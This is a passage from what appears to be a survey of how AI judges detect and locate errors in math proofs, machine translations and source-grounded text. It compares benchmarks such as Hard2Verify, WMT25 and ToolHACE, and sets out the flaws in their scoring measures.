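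To test this idea, they collected cases where the judge rejected a wrong step on one attempt and accepted it on another. They recorded the model's internal activity at the paragraph break just before it discussed that step. They then averaged the recordings for each outcome and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference to the model's activity at every paragraph break made the judge stricter. At the best setting, it accepted a third fewer flawed solutions, and in the example it worked out the correct result, *x* + 59. A second direction, built from sound solutions, made the judge more lenient and cut false alarms by 57%.

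Pushing every judgment in the same direction reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small classifier to estimate from the model's internal activity whether a solution is sound, and used that estimate to choose which way to push. They did not push at paragraph breaks where the model already leaned the right way, since doing so could make it name the wrong step. With FARE-20B, a model trained as a judge, this method raised the share of errors located in Hard2Verify from 29% to 37% and the share of sound solutions accepted from 76% to 81%. Strictness therefore caused some of the mistakes, but the judge still failed to locate most of the errors.

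Taking a majority vote over several attempts helped less. With eight votes, the version of Qwen3-8B that reasons before answering accepted 92% of sound solutions, up from 79%, but the share of errors it located rose only from 18.0% to 18.8%. One likely reason is that all votes for "sound" count together, while votes for "flawed" are split among different steps.

### Checking small pieces with Lean

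Wang and colleagues try to improve both error detection and error location by checking a proof in small pieces. Their system, FaithSieve, uses Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They tested it on 350 olympiad-style proofs in algebra and number theory and 200 proofs in university textbook subjects. GPT-4o wrote all the proofs without being told to make mistakes, and doctoral students in mathematics marked the first error in each flawed proof.

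Six models first judged the proofs directly, answering only with "correct" or a step number. Each cell in the middle columns gives binary accuracy and then exact accuracy:

| Judge | Olympiad | University | Flawed proofs flagged at the wrong step (olympiad, university) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88.3%, 72.3% | 87.0%, 75.0% | 28%, 34% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 82.9%, 70.9% | 77.5%, 70.0% | 21%, 21% |
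| Opus-4.6 | 89.1%, 71.7% | 77.0%, 64.5% | 31%, 36% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 71.1%, 48.0% | 82.0%, 72.0% | 41%, 29% |
| GLM-5.1 | 78.6%, 57.7% | 75.5%, 66.0% | 37%, 27% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 76.0%, 53.7% | 76.5%, 61.0% | 40%, 44% |

The last column is calculated from the difference between the two accuracies and the number of flawed proofs (197 in the olympiad set and 70 in the university set). GPT-5.4 has a smaller raw gap on the university proofs (12 points against 16) only because most of them are sound. It misplaced the error in a larger share of the flawed university proofs than of the flawed olympiad proofs.

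GPT-5.4 was also too strict on this material. It rejected 33 of the 153 sound olympiad proofs but missed only 8 of the 197 flawed ones.

FaithSieve first has a language model split each step into small moves, such as deriving a fact, rewriting an expression or dividing a problem into cases. For each move, the model records the assumptions and the goal before and after. This matters because it is easy to give Lean the wrong statement to check. If a solution goes from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, a Lean proof that *a* implies *c* doesn't show that either move was valid.

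An olympiad proof splits into about 16 moves on average. The model rates how suspicious each move is, and the system selects about five to check more closely. For each of these, it states what must be true for the move to be valid, which Wang and colleagues call an obligation. A calculator program checks the obligations that are simple arithmetic, and Lean checks the rest.

In one example, a proof about writing *X*² + 7 as a sum of squares of polynomials uses the four polynomials *X*² + 2, −1, −1 and −1. The obligation is that their squares add up to *X*² + 7, and Lean proves that they do not. With *X* = 1, for instance, the squares add up to 12 instead of 8. The system then traces this result back to the numbered step containing the claim.

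Before Lean's result can count, a model checks whether the Lean statement has the same meaning as the obligation. It scores the premises, the conclusion and the statement as a whole from 0 to 1, and combines them:

faithfulness = √(premises × conclusion) × whole statement

A low score on any of the three lowers the result, so a statement that drops a necessary assumption should fail even if its conclusion is right. If a statement fails, the model revises it. If it still fails, or if Lean finds neither a proof nor a disproof within ten minutes, the system treats the obligation as undecided. The system then names the earliest step that it has reliable evidence against. If there is no such step, the model weighs all the results and gives its own answer.

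With GPT-5.4, the full system has a binary accuracy of 93.7% and an exact accuracy of 81.4% on the olympiad set, and 92.5% and 84.5% on the university set. The counts show where the gains come from:

| | Olympiad, direct | Olympiad, FaithSieve | University, direct | University, FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proofs rejected | 33 | 14 | 22 | 9 |
| Flawed proofs accepted | 8 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
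| Flawed proofs flagged at the wrong step | 56 | 43 | 24 | 16 |
| Conditional localization rate | 70% | 77% | 64% | 75% |

On the olympiad set, FaithSieve gives the exact answer for 32 more proofs than the direct judge. Of these, 19 are sound proofs that it no longer rejects and 13 are flawed proofs where it now finds the right step. Most of the improvement therefore comes from correcting GPT-5.4's strictness. Localization does improve, however, and the comparison is fair because both methods flag 189 flawed proofs. The gap narrows from 16.0 to 12.3 points on the olympiad set and from 12.0 to 8.0 on the university set. Most of the remaining mistakes are wrong locations in correctly flagged proofs.

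Wang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed, reusing stored results from the full version where they could. When GPT-5.4 received proofs already divided into moves, with no further checks, its binary accuracy hardly changed, but it misplaced the error in 45 olympiad proofs instead of 56. The full system reduced this number only to 43 but raised binary accuracy by another five points. This suggests that dividing the proof mainly helps to locate the error, while the later checks mainly help to decide whether the proof is correct. However, a version with checks in ordinary language but without Lean misplaced the error in 51 proofs, so the evidence is not entirely consistent.

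Two of the reduced versions did worse than the direct judge. One checked whole steps instead of small moves, and its exact accuracy was 60.9%. The other relaxed the faithfulness check and scored 70.9%. Evidently, a Lean proof of the wrong statement can be worse than no Lean proof. But the faithfulness check is itself unreliable. When two experts audited 135 Lean statements, they found that the check had accepted 105 of the 115 faithful ones but also 13 of the 20 unfaithful ones.

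The gap between binary and exact accuracy can widen even when both scores improve. On 200 solutions from BIG-Bench Mistake, half of them flawed, FaithSieve raised the binary accuracy of the small model Qwen3.5-9B from 56.5% to 74.5% and its exact accuracy from 51.0% to 61.0%, so the gap grew from 5.5 to 13.5 points. The direct judge had the smaller gap because its verdicts were barely better than chance.

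With GPT-5.4, FaithSieve uses 137 times as much text per problem as the direct judge. To check whether the extra computation alone could explain the gains, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B judge each BIG-Bench Mistake solution directly many times, using a similar amount of computation. A vote over 241 judgments had an exact accuracy of 51.0%, no better than one judgment. For 90 of the 200 solutions, the model gave the same answer all 241 times.

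### Research proofs

Much current research mathematics uses concepts that nobody has yet defined in Lean, so two other projects do the detailed checking in ordinary language instead.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) uses an agent to rewrite every step of a proof in more detail. For each step, the agent lists what comes from the proof itself, what comes from the literature and what is trivial. It may approve a step only if it has a proof or a precise source for every outside result. If it finds a flaw, it must re-examine the step before rejecting the proof. It also rejects a proof after five consecutive rounds without progress.

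Sun tested the agent on 21 AI-written proofs from First Proof, a set of research problems contributed by mathematicians. To succeed on a flawed proof, the agent had to reject it and identify an offending step. It did so for all ten, but it also rejected three of the eleven valid proofs, one of which relied on a convention of its field that the agent did not know. This gave the agent a score of 18 out of 21. The same model also scored 18 when it read one sentence at a time without the detailed records, missing one flawed proof and rejecting two valid ones. The strict rules seem to have led the agent to catch one more flawed proof and reject one more valid one.

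The proofs and experts' comments on them are public, so they may have been in the models' training data. Gemini 3.1 Pro got all 21 right when asked only to find flaws or gaps, and Sun suspects that it had already been exposed to the material. With so few proofs, both results are weak evidence of how the methods would do on new mathematics.

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite the whole proof as short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. The model then checks each module separately, assuming the modules it depends on are correct, and a final step matches the model's objections to places in the original proof. In one olympiad solution, an early result shows that a set cannot contain both *d* and −*d*. A later lemma uses this as if all nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The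 mistake is easy to miss in a long proof, but in the rewritten version the early result appears right next to the argument that misuses it.

On Hard2Verify, Barkallah and colleagues compared this method with direct judging, using GPT-5.4 mini for both and combining the objections from eight runs. Both found about 90% of all wrong steps, but the new method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. The new method had no consistent advantage in precision when they scored only the verdict on the whole proof, so the benefit is clearer for localization than for detection.

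They also collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors later disclosed an error in a particular lemma or theorem. Even with eight runs, both methods missed roughly 40% of these errors. The methods flagged several other places per paper, but some of those may be real mistakes that the authors never reported.

Their last test requires the judge to explain each error correctly as well as locate it. Expert referees had found 24 errors in the test's 16 AI-written proofs, which come from the second round of First Proof. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, one run of the new method found 66% of the errors, compared with 54% for direct judging, a difference of about three errors. About three-quarters of the objections were correct with either method. GPT-5.5 also turned the referees' reports into the list of errors and decided which objections matched it, so the scores depend partly on the model under test.

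## Marking translation errors word by word

Any word in a translation may be wrong, and one sentence may contain several unrelated errors. Translation researchers often have two or three people mark the same text, so they can compare an AI judge with a second human as well as with an answer key.

Some automatic evaluators compare a machine translation with a reference translation written by a professional. In quality estimation, the judge has only the source text and the machine translation, as is usual with new texts. Much of this research takes place at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Its organizers release translations, teams submit their systems' judgments, and the organizers compare these with human annotations.

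### From marked words to a score

WMT's human annotators use two schemes. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), they mark each error span and give it a category, such as mistranslation or punctuation, and a severity. The score is calculated from these marks. According to Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, a minor error generally carries a one-point penalty and a major error a five-point penalty. In Error Span Annotation (ESA), annotators mark spans and severities without categories, then use these marks as a guide when choosing a score on a slider from 0 ("broken") to 100 ("perfect").

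In an example from Lavie and colleagues, the Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" ("We don't speak Italian") is translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" If an annotator marks "I" and "Spanish" as major errors and the exclamation mark as a minor one, the MQM score is −5 − 5 − 1 = −11. An ESA annotator might mark the same three spans and set the slider to 25, the score in the example.

Suppose an AI judge marks "speak" instead of "Spanish" but otherwise agrees with the annotator. Its MQM score of −11 matches the annotator's exactly, but its character F1 is only 0.25. The judge marked seven characters and the annotator marked nine, with two in common.

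Omissions are awkward for both schemes because annotators can't mark words that aren't in the translation. Under the guidelines in *Contrastive ESA* (2026), annotators highlight a special "missing" tag instead.

### Taggers and models that write lists

A tagger splits the translation into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts whether each one is part of an error and, if so, how severe the error is. xCOMET, which WMT25 used as a baseline, works this way and also predicts a score for the whole segment. Each label belongs to a token, so xCOMET's marks always have a definite position.

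Other systems have a language model write out a list of errors. GEMBA-MQM prompts a general model, originally GPT-4, to produce an MQM-style list. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues at Google, 2025) presents GemSpanEval, a version of the open model Gemma 3 trained on WMT's past MQM annotations. For each error, it quotes the wrong words and gives a severity and a category. A program then has to find those words in the translation.

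This search fails if the words occur more than once. One German translation in the paper contains the phrase "im Büro mit Zimmerpflanzen oder im Urlaub" ("in the office with houseplants or on holiday"). If a model reports an error in "im", a text search finds three matches, including one inside "Zimmerpflanzen". GemSpanEval therefore also outputs context for any ambiguous span, adding neighbouring words until the string occurs only once, as "oder im Urlaub" does. In Chinese and Japanese, it adds one character at a time.

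In the English–German data from WMT24, 21% of error spans were ambiguous in this way, but adding context raised character F1 by only 0.08 points. Ambiguous spans are mostly punctuation marks and short common words. In GemSpanEval's WMT25 output, they made up 22% of the spans but only 5% of the marked characters, so the improvement has little effect on a score that counts characters.

Neither design was clearly better on the WMT24 data. The largest xCOMET model averaged a character F1 of 20.5 over three language pairs, and GemSpanEval averaged 20.3. Juraska and colleagues trained a version on some of the test data, including the Japanese–Chinese answers, and it still scored only 37.1 on that pair. They had not trained it long enough to memorize the answers, but they also note that the task depends heavily on the annotators' habits, which vary between years and languages.

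### Scores and spans at WMT25

WMT25 covered 16 language pairs, with source texts chosen to be difficult. One task was to score each segment, often a whole paragraph, and another was to mark its errors. For 14 of the pairs, the organizers had a second set of human annotations, which they scored as if it came from another system. Their main measure for spans was character F1, with half credit for marking the right place with the wrong severity. Here are some of the results, in percent:

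| Translation | Second human | GemSpanEval | xCOMET-XXL | AIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Maasai | 93.4 | 35.4 | 17.3 | 28.3 |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.0 | 20.6 | 11.5 | 4.6 |
| English to Icelandic | 38.2 | 22.3 | 28.7 | 14.6 |
| English to Ukrainian | 36.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 9.0 |
| English to Czech | 18.2 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 9.9 |
| English to Chinese | 12.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Average of the 14 pairs | 40.0 | 13.0 | 11.9 | 11.7 |

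AIP uses OpenAI reasoning models that insert tags around the errors in the translation. The averages in the table come from the scores for the individual pairs. Lavie and colleagues give the human average as 47.5, which does not match the 14 scores they list.

Even 40.0 overstates how well people agree on the position of ordinary errors. Some translation systems wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script, and annotators often marked whole segments as wrong. Without the four language pairs where such failures were most common (Maasai, Arabic, Bhojpuri and Serbian), the second human averages 27.1 and GemSpanEval 10.1.

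Lavie and colleagues evaluated whole-segment scores by measuring how often a scoring system agreed with the annotator about which of two translations of the same text was better, or whether they were tied. The best system agreed 55.8% of the time. GPT-4.1, prompted without a reference, agreed 48.9% of the time and placed 18th. But it tied for first at ranking whole translation systems by their average scores, evidently because many of its mistakes on single segments cancel out when averaged.

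The test closest to a plain verdict measured how well systems could pick out catastrophic translations, those with an ESA score below 10. For Serbian, the second human had an F1 of 86% and GPT-4.1 had 74%. For Arabic, the figures were 98% and 84%, but a control system that reads only the source text scored 76%. The same control scored 8% on Serbian, so GPT-4.1's result there reflects the translations. The best system's span score for Serbian was 22.5%, compared with 60.0% for the second human. The two tests covered different systems, and the organizers chose each system's threshold on the test data, so these results are only a rough sign that verdicts are closer to human level than spans are.

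WMT26 has a better design for comparing error detection with error location, because systems were asked to mark error spans, give a score and answer yes or no to whether each segment is free of errors, all for the same translations (WMT, 2026). The organizers score the yes-or-no answers by their correlation with the human labels, so a system gains nothing by always answering "yes".

One entry, *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026), derives all three answers from a single list of errors. It labels a segment error-free only if the list is empty, so one false alarm is enough to misjudge a correct segment. It can also detect some inconsistencies, such as a term translated in two ways, without marking their location, because they have no single position.

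### What was wrong with the scoring

The low span scores could partly reflect flaws in the measures. In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) tested this by deliberately making the judges' answers worse and checking whether the scores fell.

They first lengthened every span at both ends. Some earlier studies count two spans as a match if they overlap by even one character. This rule proved too lenient, as the scores rose simply because longer spans are more likely to overlap another span. Requiring identical boundaries was too strict, since adding a few characters to each span brought the scores close to zero.

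Next they deleted some of the judges' marks at random. The scores rose again when they computed F1 separately for each translation and averaged the results (macro-averaging). This happened because many translations contain no errors, and a judge that marks nothing in them gets a perfect score on each one. In one test set 77% of translations had no errors, so a judge that never marked anything would score 77%. Micro-averaging, which pools the spans from all translations before computing F1, would give the same judge a score of zero.

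WMT25's main measure did pool the results, but it counted characters, so long errors weighed more than short ones. If a text has one error of 60 characters and three of five characters each, a judge that finds only the long one has a recall of 80%, despite missing three of the four errors. Weighting errors by length makes little sense for MQM or ESA, where an error's severity doesn't depend on its length.

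Perrella and colleagues recommend pairing each of the judge's spans with at most one reference span and giving partial credit for overlap:

precision = average over the judge's spans of (overlap ÷ length of the judge's span)

recall = average over the reference spans of (overlap ÷ length of the reference span)

Unpaired spans count as zero, and the averages run over the whole test set. The change matters most for judges that mark very little. One version of AutoLQA ranks first of 13 on the MQM part of WMT25 with macro-averaging but last with the recommended method, because its recall is only about 6%. Even the best system, Qwen3 235B with a simple prompt, reaches an F1 of only 22.4.

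To compare judges with people, Perrella and colleagues turned to older test sets in which three different people had annotated every translation. They avoided the double annotations from WMT25 because the same person might have made both, which would inflate the agreement. With one person's marks as the reference, the F1 scores were:

| Test set | First human | Second human | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3 235B |
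|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 43.6 | 41.3 | 31.1 | 29.4 |
| English–German, 2023 | 36.7 | 38.2 | 32.4 | 30.8 |
| English–Chinese, 2022 | 27.5 | 30.0 | 26.5 | 29.9 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 39.8 | 42.1 | 40.0 | 39.8 |

People are clearly better than AI judges on English–German, but on the other two language pairs the best AI judge is about as good as a human annotator. So the gap is much smaller here than in the WMT25 averages.

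### Translation errors in benchmarks

Developers often test models in other languages on machine-translated exam questions, where one wrong word can change the right answer. In a French version of a question about morality, for example, the answer "Wrong" became "Faux", which means "false". For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark the errors in 225 such items, 25 in each of nine languages. The researchers then compared the spans the linguists marked with those marked by four language models and xCOMET-XXL.

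GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.55, xCOMET-XXL 0.28, Mistral-Large 0.23, GPT-4o-mini 0.15 and Llama 4 0.13. The scoring was fairly lenient about boundaries, counting two spans as a match if they shared at least 80% of the shorter one. GPT-5.2 still found only 44% of the linguists' spans. The study had only one linguist per language, so there is no measure of how well a second one would have done.

Some of the disagreement is about whether a mistake came from the source text or the translation. One English question says "terrestrial plants" where it should say "planets", and the German translation repeats the error. A judge that marks the German word has found a real mistake but wrongly blamed the translation. About 14% of Mistral-Large's marks overlapped with source problems like this, compared with 8% of the linguists' and 6% of GPT-5.2's. But GPT-5.2 also identified the source problems, which may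 bias the comparison in its favour.

Inexact boundaries also lower the scores. Thellmann and colleagues tested this on a separate set of 1,407 translations, each with one known error. On errors of meaning, Mistral-Large's F1 was 0.34 when its marks had to match the error exactly and 0.60 when they could include up to three extra tokens on either side. Many of its apparent failures were therefore marks in the right place that extended too far.

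A judge that is poor at locating translation errors may still help someone decide which questions to recheck. Thellmann and colleagues tested whether eight other models did worse on questions whose translation a judge had flagged for at least one error. After allowing for whether each model could answer the English original, accuracy was 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points lower on flagged translations, depending on which of four language models had done the flagging. The drop was significant for all four judges, including Llama 4, whose marked spans rarely matched the linguists'. This is a correlation, and the size of the drop doesn't directly measure how accurate the flags are.

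### Good scores from badly placed spans

A judge can also give good overall scores while marking the wrong words, as in the example where "speak" was marked instead of "Spanish", because a false alarm in one place can offset a missed error in another. Perrella and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why people are still mostly better at marking error spans, even though Proietti and colleagues had found, on the same test sets, that automatic systems consistently matched or beat human annotators at scoring translations.

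Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompts*, measured both abilities on 600 English–Russian translations, two for each source text. Professional linguists marked the errors, and the researchers checked how well each judge matched their spans and how often it picked the better translation of each pair:

| Annotator or judge | Span F1 | Better translation picked |
|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 45.5% | 75.3% |
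| ORBIT, combining three models | 52.1% | 69.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with ESA guidelines | 36.2% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.4 with GEMBA-MQM prompt | 31.3% | 58.7% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 24.3% | 58.3% |
| WMT's own annotators | 20.6% | 42.7% |

GPT-5.4 with the ESA guidelines locates errors much more accurately than xCOMET-XXL but is worse at picking the better translation. Popov and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried different prompts with GPT-5.2. With the prompt that had the best span F1 (39.3%), the model picked the better translation 56.7% of the time, compared with 60.7% for the prompt that had the worst (27.0%). A team that chose its judge by how often it picks the better translation could easily end up with one that is worse at showing a translator what to fix.

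### Human disagreement and the ceiling

Low agreement between people limits how high a judge can score, but a judge can still exceed the level of human agreement. ORBIT, the set of prompts and models that Popov and colleagues developed, matches the experts' spans better than another expert does.

An AI judge can agree with experts more than they agree with each other if the experts disagree mostly because each of them misses errors. Suppose a text has ten real errors and each of two experts notices five at random. On average they have 2.5 in common, so each has an F1 of about 50% against the other. A perfect judge that marks all ten has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50% against either expert. Its F1 is 67%, which is higher than the experts' but still far below 100%.

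ORBIT's results look somewhat like this. Its precision is close to the other expert's (45.8% versus 44.3%), but its recall is higher (60.3% versus 46.8%). Popov and colleagues used the one-character matching rule, which favours long spans, although they also checked their results with other rules.

Two other papers give evidence that people miss many errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026), annotators reviewed existing marks made by themselves, another person or an automatic system. The annotations improved, mostly because the reviewers found errors that the first pass had missed. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares WMT's annotators with professional translators following a more detailed procedure called RATE. The professionals marked 90% of the errors that WMT's annotators found, but WMT's annotators marked only 21% of the errors that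 the professionals found.

An AI judge loses precision when it marks a real error that such a reference omits. Some of the false alarms at WMT are probably real errors that the annotators missed, so the low scores there partly reflect incomplete annotations. Incomplete annotations can also make a judge worse when they are used as examples in its prompt. Popov and colleagues found that adding examples from WMT's annotators lowered GPT-5.2's span F1 from 39.3% to 37.0%, whereas adding examples that several experts had agreed on raised it.

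People also disagree about what counts as an error, for instance when a phrase is merely awkward, and no judge can match both of two annotators who apply different standards. Human agreement is still a useful comparison, and most judges have not reached it. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), which covers 70 language pairs, finds that on most measures people agree with each other about spans significantly more than four language models agree with people. The exceptions all involve Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the human annotators more than they agreed with each other on major errors, mistranslations and "non-translation", the category for passages so bad that annotators cannot pick out separate errors.

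## Marking unsupported claims in generated text

Language models often write from a source, such as a document to summarize, a set of search results or the output of a program. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a claim that the source does not support. Many also use it for false statements made without any source, but the two are different, since an unsupported claim can be true.

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an article reporting that Philips sold over 250,000 units on Amazon, and that the police investigated the company for a month and concluded that it could carry on without restrictions. A faulty summary claims that Amazon had record sales, and that the police investigated it for a month and ordered it to cease operations. At the response level, a judge only has to decide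 whether the summary contains an unsupported claim. At the claim level, it has to identify which sentences or facts are unsupported, and at the span level it has to mark the exact words.

### Ways of checking a text against its source

A prompted judge is a general language model that receives the source, the text and instructions, then quotes the unsupported words or puts tags around them. A token classifier labels each token as supported or unsupported, like the taggers used for translation. It is usually much smaller than a prompted judge, but it needs thousands of labelled examples.

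Other systems split the text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and check them one by one. This locates errors only approximately. "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" is wrong about both the company and the order, but the label "unsupported" doesn't show which parts are wrong. The system has also reworded the text, so someone still has to find the original words. One mistake can also make several facts wrong, as the mix-up between Amazon and Philips does.

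The boundaries of a span can be unclear, and a span doesn't always show what is wrong. For example, marking the whole phrase about the police order might suggest that somebody else gave the order.

### Matching descriptions instead of spans

Peisakhovsky and colleagues avoid these problems by having judges describe each error in a sentence. Their benchmark, FINAL, contains 1,405 summaries, each with a reference list of errors. GPT-4o matches the judge's descriptions to the reference list, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92 compared with human matching.

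Of the four 2024 models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an F1 of 0.67 when it reasoned before answering. The four models averaged 0.60 with this method and 0.55 when they had to split the summary into atomic facts first.

When asked directly whether a summary was consistent with its source, the models raised few false alarms but missed many flawed summaries. They detected flawed summaries with a higher F1 when they were asked to list all errors and any non-empty list counted as a verdict of "flawed". Even perfect verdicts would not have helped them much with finding the errors. When the researchers used the correct labels to remove all the sound summaries, the average F1 for finding errors rose only from 0.60 to 0.63, and the models still missed 43% of the errors.

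The errors missed most often were true statements that the source didn't contain. For example, a summary might name the asteroid Ryugu when the article says only that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid. After annotators replaced such details with similar but false ones, 88.1% of the errors were detected. Some might have been detected on a second attempt even without the change, since the test started with errors that had been missed. Still, the result suggests the model was partly checking whether claims were true instead of whether the source supported them.

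### Answers based on the output of a tool

Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHACE*, study answers that a model writes after calling a tool, such as a search engine or a database. Even if the tool returns the right information, the model can misreport it. The benchmark has three kinds of error that a judge can mark:

- The answer contradicts the tool's output, for instance by reporting 30 "buy" ratings for a share when the tool returned 17.
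- The answer adds information that the output doesn't support.
- The answer offers or claims an action that no available tool can perform, such as booking a restaurant.

A fourth kind, leaving out information that the user asked for, has no span.

Ivanov and colleagues planted many of the errors by editing the answer or the tool's output. Others are natural errors by small open models, and AI judges labelled these. The test set has 11,606 answers, of which 5,252 are sound. The builders also removed some giveaways, such as a closing offer beginning "Would you like", which appeared in 99% of the answers with an impossible action in an early version.

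The table shows F1 scores out of 100. The score for whole answers averages the F1 for sound answers and for each of the three kinds of error.

| Judge | Whole answers | Spans (average) | Contradicted values | Added information | Impossible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 64.5 | 65.5 | 52.8 | 66.8 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 65.0 | 65.8 | 51.0 | 68.9 | 77.5 |
| Kimi 2.6, prompted | 65.9 | 67.8 | 56.1 | 73.8 | 73.6 |
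| ModernBERT-large, trained | 93.6 | 64.7 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, trained | 93.4 | 76.1 | 67.4 | 82.2 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, trained | 95.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 | 83.5 | 81.6 |

The scores for detection and localization cover different answers. The localization score counts only flawed answers where the judge recognized the type of error, so false alarms on sound answers lower the detection score but not the localization score. This complicates comparing the two scores, which seem to show a gap of 29 points for ModernBERT-large, a token classifier, and none for GPT-5.4-mini.

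The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. The whole-answer score for each kind of error seems to be calculated from the sound answers plus the answers with that error. If so, flagging every answer would score 31.3, 46.9 and 36.7 for the three kinds, exactly the scores of one model that flagged nearly everything. Under the same assumption, GPT-5.4-mini caught nearly 90% of the flawed answers but also flagged about a third of the sound ones, while ModernBERT-large caught about 94% and flagged only 2% of the sound ones. The trained model's higher whole-answer score therefore comes mostly from avoiding false alarms.

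One likely cause of the false alarms is how the benchmark treats polite offers at the end of an answer. The prompt tells judges to count unrequested offers as errors. But the builders had also added such offers to sound answers, along with tools that could carry them out, so that the phrase "Would you like" wouldn't give away which answers contained errors.

The prompt also tells judges that an unrequested offer is "almost always" in the final sentences, which probably contributes to the high span scores for impossible actions. Contradicted values are harder to mark accurately, because a span must have an IoU of at least 0.75 with the reference. If the wrong value is "30" and the judge marks "30 buy", the IoU is only 0.33.

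Leaving out unrecognized errors can also hide a serious failure. On a test set labelled "RU", presumably a Russian version, the trained Qwen3.5-2B scored only 46.6 for whole answers but 73.8 for spans.

The trained models can be compared more fairly because their scores for whole answers are within two points of each other. Qwen3.5-2B's span score is 14 points higher than ModernBERT-large's, possibly because Qwen writes out each span as a unit, while ModernBERT, a token classifier, labels word by word. If the classifier misses a word in the middle of a sentence, it produces two short spans, and both may overlap too little with the reference to count.

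Locating errors also depended more on suitable training data than detecting them did. When Ivanov and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on RAGTruth, a set of human-marked answers that involve no tool calls, it scored 72.0 for whole answers but only 44.3 for spans. As in translation, this is probably partly because annotators' habits differ between datasets.

The paper's text is inconsistent with its table on the effect of adding examples to the prompt. According to the text, examples sharply lowered span scores and left the verdicts on whole answers about the same. In the table, span scores changed by less than two points, while GPT-5.4-mini's score for whole answers fell from 64.5 to 55.3.

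### Frequent and rare errors

The share of text that is wrong has a large effect on the difference between scores for sentences and spans. Huang and Lane (2026), in *SHAM-Bench*, combined nine sets of human-marked texts, 6,461 in all, and scored judges on both. These are the results for GPT-5-mini, prompted and with reasoning:

| Material | Unsupported words | Sentence F1 | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
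| Summaries, mostly by older models | 46.6% | 0.885 | 0.514 |
| Short answers (Mu-SHROOM) | 32.6% | 0.944 | 0.642 |
| Biographies | 22.7% | 0.784 | 0.525 |
| Summaries by newer models (FaithBench) | 15.4% | 0.493 | 0.387 |
| Long answers (FAVABench) | 14.2% | 0.450 | 0.260 |
| Translations | 13.6% | 0.759 | 0.435 |
| Answers from a document (RAGTruth) | 4.1% | 0.610 | 0.603 |
| Text written from data (RAGTruth) | 4.0% | 0.635 | 0.528 |
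| Summaries (RAGTruth) | 3.0% | 0.569 | 0.541 |

The difference is 37 points for the older summaries and less than one point for RAGTruth's answers from a document. The small difference doesn't show that GPT-5-mini locates errors in those answers almost perfectly, because Huang and Lane use macro-averaging. A judge that leaves an error-free text unmarked gets full marks on it for both sentences and spans. If most texts are error-free, the two averages will be close even if the judge is poor at marking the errors in the rest.

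About 91% of the older summaries contain an error, and they average only 20 words, so most are probably a single sentence. Flagging every summary would then score about 0.91, better than GPT-5-mini's 0.885. Much of the 37-point difference exists because guessing works well for sentences and badly for spans.

The average over the six task types also favours models trained on part of the benchmark. A version of Llama 2 trained on RAGTruth has the highest average span F1, 0.518, compared with 0.498 for GPT-5-mini. The Llama model scores 0.865 on RAGTruth's answers based on a document but 0.357 on the older summaries. RAGTruth's training summaries rarely contain many errors, and the model marks little text even where errors are common.

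GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped at least part of 74.9% of the 10,066 spans that people had marked. This is a lenient test, since marking the whole text would score 100%. The boundaries were often far off. Marks that were too long exceeded the human ones by an average of 23 words, and marks that were too short missed an average of 31.

Huang and Lane then had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini had missed completely. GPT-5.4 attributed 64% of them to mistakes by the human annotators, such as marking an acceptable paraphrase. If that is right, GPT-5-mini overlooked only about one in ten real errors. However, no expert checked the classification, and GPT-5.4 might accept the same unsupported claims that GPT-5-mini did. Human annotators do make mistakes, though, and Peisakhovsky and colleagues found errors in 128 of 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent.

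### Scientific and cultural errors

Partial overlap between the marked and correct spans was rare in *ReFACT*, which tested models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,001 answers from a science forum. A language model had planted an error in each answer by reversing a claim or swapping a term, such as "RNA" for "DNA". GPT-4o located 66% of the reversed claims and 47% of the swapped terms, while Llama-3.3-70B located 69% and 13%, respectively. Part of the difference between the error types comes from span length, since the correct span is a whole sentence for a reversed claim but a short phrase for a swapped term.

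However, differences in span boundaries explain few of the mistakes with swapped terms. Across all models, 90.6% of the wrong spans did not overlap the error. About 61% were unrelated to it, and many of these were other prominent scientific terms.

GPT-4o's verdicts in the same study were right 67% of the time, which is a score of 0.34 after correcting for chance. This is lower than its score for locating either kind of error, as the signal-detection model would predict. The comparison is approximate because the judges knew there was an error when they had to locate it.

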